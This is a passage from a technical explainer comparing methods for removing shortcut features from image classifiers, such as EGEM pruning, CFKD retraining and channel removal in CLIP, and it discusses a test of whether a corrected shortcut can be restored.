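CFKD also kept working when the correlation was total and the rare groups were empty, where DFR and RR-ClArC do not apply. A strong correlation alone is not a problem for EGEM, because it never uses the original training data. But EGEM needs approved images of untagged horses, and a classifier that had learned only the tag would call every untagged horse a car, leaving no horses to approve. EGEM can only remove strategies, while CFKD retrains the network and so can teach it the shape of a horse.

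The comparison leaves out EGEM, although two of its three inventors, Müller and Montavon, are among the authors. To represent explanation-based methods, the authors chose P-ClArC as the founding method and RR-ClArC as the best one they knew of.

The published results don't allow a direct comparison. With two equally common classes, average group accuracy is the mean of clean and poisoned accuracy, and by that measure PCA-EGEM raised the film-review classifier from 71.2 to 89.5. That is a larger gain than most in the table, but it comes from a different task with a planted sentence. Both papers use the celebrity portraits, but Linhardt and colleagues reported recall for each attribute rather than accuracy for each group. A fair comparison would test both approaches with and without the artifact in the user's data, since each is built for one of these cases.

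### The 2026 repeat

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender published a new comparison of Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They re-implemented the methods, but both had worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent check of CFKD. The comparison also doesn't include EGEM. The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent.

The researchers used a harsher set-up, running each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis, the heatmap-clustering method that had exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a tag. The clustering struggled when the features were complex or a group was very small, which is when a user most needs it.

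They also kept the shortcut in the validation data, as it would be in practice, so hardly any validation images went against it. This made tuning unreliable, as described earlier, because each rare group had only two validation images. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time still gets both right 36 percent of the time. Earlier studies often avoided the problem by validating on data with plenty of images from the rare groups.

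EGEM's slack rule needs no rare images, so it can use a few hundred clean ones to get a fairly stable estimate of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is easier to measure, but it only helps limit the damage from pruning, whereas even a noisy result on two tagged cars gives some evidence about the shortcut.

### Removing text detectors from CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues found a shortcut first and then pruned it. They traced the false alarms in COVID-19 detection to PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model that responds to printed text. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, PubMedCLIP inherited this from CLIP, the general image model it was built on. CLIP learns by matching internet images with their captions, and Kauffmann and colleagues think it gives text in images so much weight because that text often helps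 with the matching.

They trained a classifier on top of CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Many garbage truck photographs have a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers pasted a similar logo onto every test image, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent, and 55 percent of the misclassified images were now labeled "garbage truck". For the other models they tested, the share was below 15 percent. In an early layer of CLIP, they then removed the channels that responded most to text.

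| Channels removed | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five channels was enough to eliminate almost the whole effect without lowering performance. Removing twenty lowered performance by about four points on both sets, and too much slack in EGEM did similar harm. Kauffmann and colleagues report this repair for CLIP but not for PubMedCLIP, so whether it would fix the false alarms is unknown.

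EGEM might not have found these channels. Police vans and fire engines often have writing on them, so approved photographs of trucks would activate text detectors, which would then keep much of their strength. Kauffmann and colleagues could cut these channels only because they already knew text was the problem.

They also argue for repairing the foundation model itself, because one repair protects every classifier built on it. EGEM is poorly suited to this because its approved data come from one task. Pruning CLIP on photographs of horses could remove what other users need, and approved data for a general model would have to cover everything people might do with it.

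EGEM guards against cues that appear after deployment, but their other repair deals with a cue that disappears. A detector of manufacturing defects relied on very fine detail and failed when a better resizing method smoothed that detail away. Blurring all images before training and use raised its F1 score with the new resizing method from 0.80 to 0.93. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The fine detail was present in the data from before the change, so a user's approved images would have contained it, and pruning by activity would have protected the shortcut.

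### Removed or only hidden

A corrected classifier may stop making shortcut errors but still contain the shortcut. In *Association Restoration Test* (July 2026), Lu and Ji try to restore the shortcut using the activations just before the last layer.

1. Within each class, it finds the direction that separates images with the spurious attribute from images without it, such as blond men from blond women.
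2. It skips the class if the two groups barely differ in that direction or if either has fewer than 20 images.
3. For each test image, it triples the distance from the class average along that direction and passes the result to the unchanged last layer.

If shortcut errors return, the last layer could still use the association. Random directions had almost no effect, so disturbing the network would not by itself explain the errors.

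Before running the restoration test, Lu and Ji trained a simple classifier to read the spurious attribute from the activations. On the celebrity portraits, it identified gender within each hair colour 77.6 percent of the time in an ordinary network and 77.4 percent on average in the corrected ones. None of the corrections had erased much of the information about gender. The restoration test did show differences between them, as these worst-group accuracies on the blond-hair task show.

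| Method | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 13.9% |
| Training on balanced groups | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 58.9% |
| DFR | 81.7% | 57.2% |
| Selective dampening | 81.1% | 33.3% |

The last four methods are almost level if judged only by the first column. On two other datasets, of birds and dogs, Group DRO and DFR lost only 9 to 11 points, so the result on portraits may overstate how fragile they are. Selective dampening is the method in the study most similar to EGEM, because it shrinks weights instead of relearning the task. But it picks the weights most involved in the unwanted association, whereas EGEM picks those that the approved data leave idle. Lu and Ji did not test EGEM, ClArC or CFKD.

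We can only infer how the test would affect a small pruning coefficient, but we can work through the effect on one neuron. In the earlier example, the tag neuron has an activation of 10 and a weight of 2, and the classifier labels an image "horse" if its score is above 1. A pruning coefficient c reduces a tagged car's activation to 10c and its score to 20c. Suppose half the cars in the test data have tags. The average tag activation among cars is then 5c, so a tagged car lies 5c above it. Tripling that distance raises the activation to 20c and the score to 40c.

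| Coefficient | Score of a tagged car | Score after the restoration test | Answer after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 | car |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.8 | car |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 | horse |

With a coefficient of 0.04, poisoned accuracy is perfect here, but modest amplification brings the shortcut back. At 0.001, that would take far more amplification than the test applies. A coefficient of zero would leave nothing to amplify in that neuron, though other neurons may carry the same information. Linhardt and colleagues report only poisoned accuracy, which cannot distinguish these cases. Weak pruning from a mild target or a large approved sample is the most likely to leave a coefficient in the middle range, where a stronger artifact could bring the shortcut back.

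An EGEM user could not run Lu and Ji's test, because it requires images labelled for the attribute the user has never seen. Researchers could run it on the original benchmarks, where they know the artifacts. Even a good result would have limits, because Lu and Ji look for one linear direction per class in a single layer, and they warn that another intervention might restore an association that their test does not.
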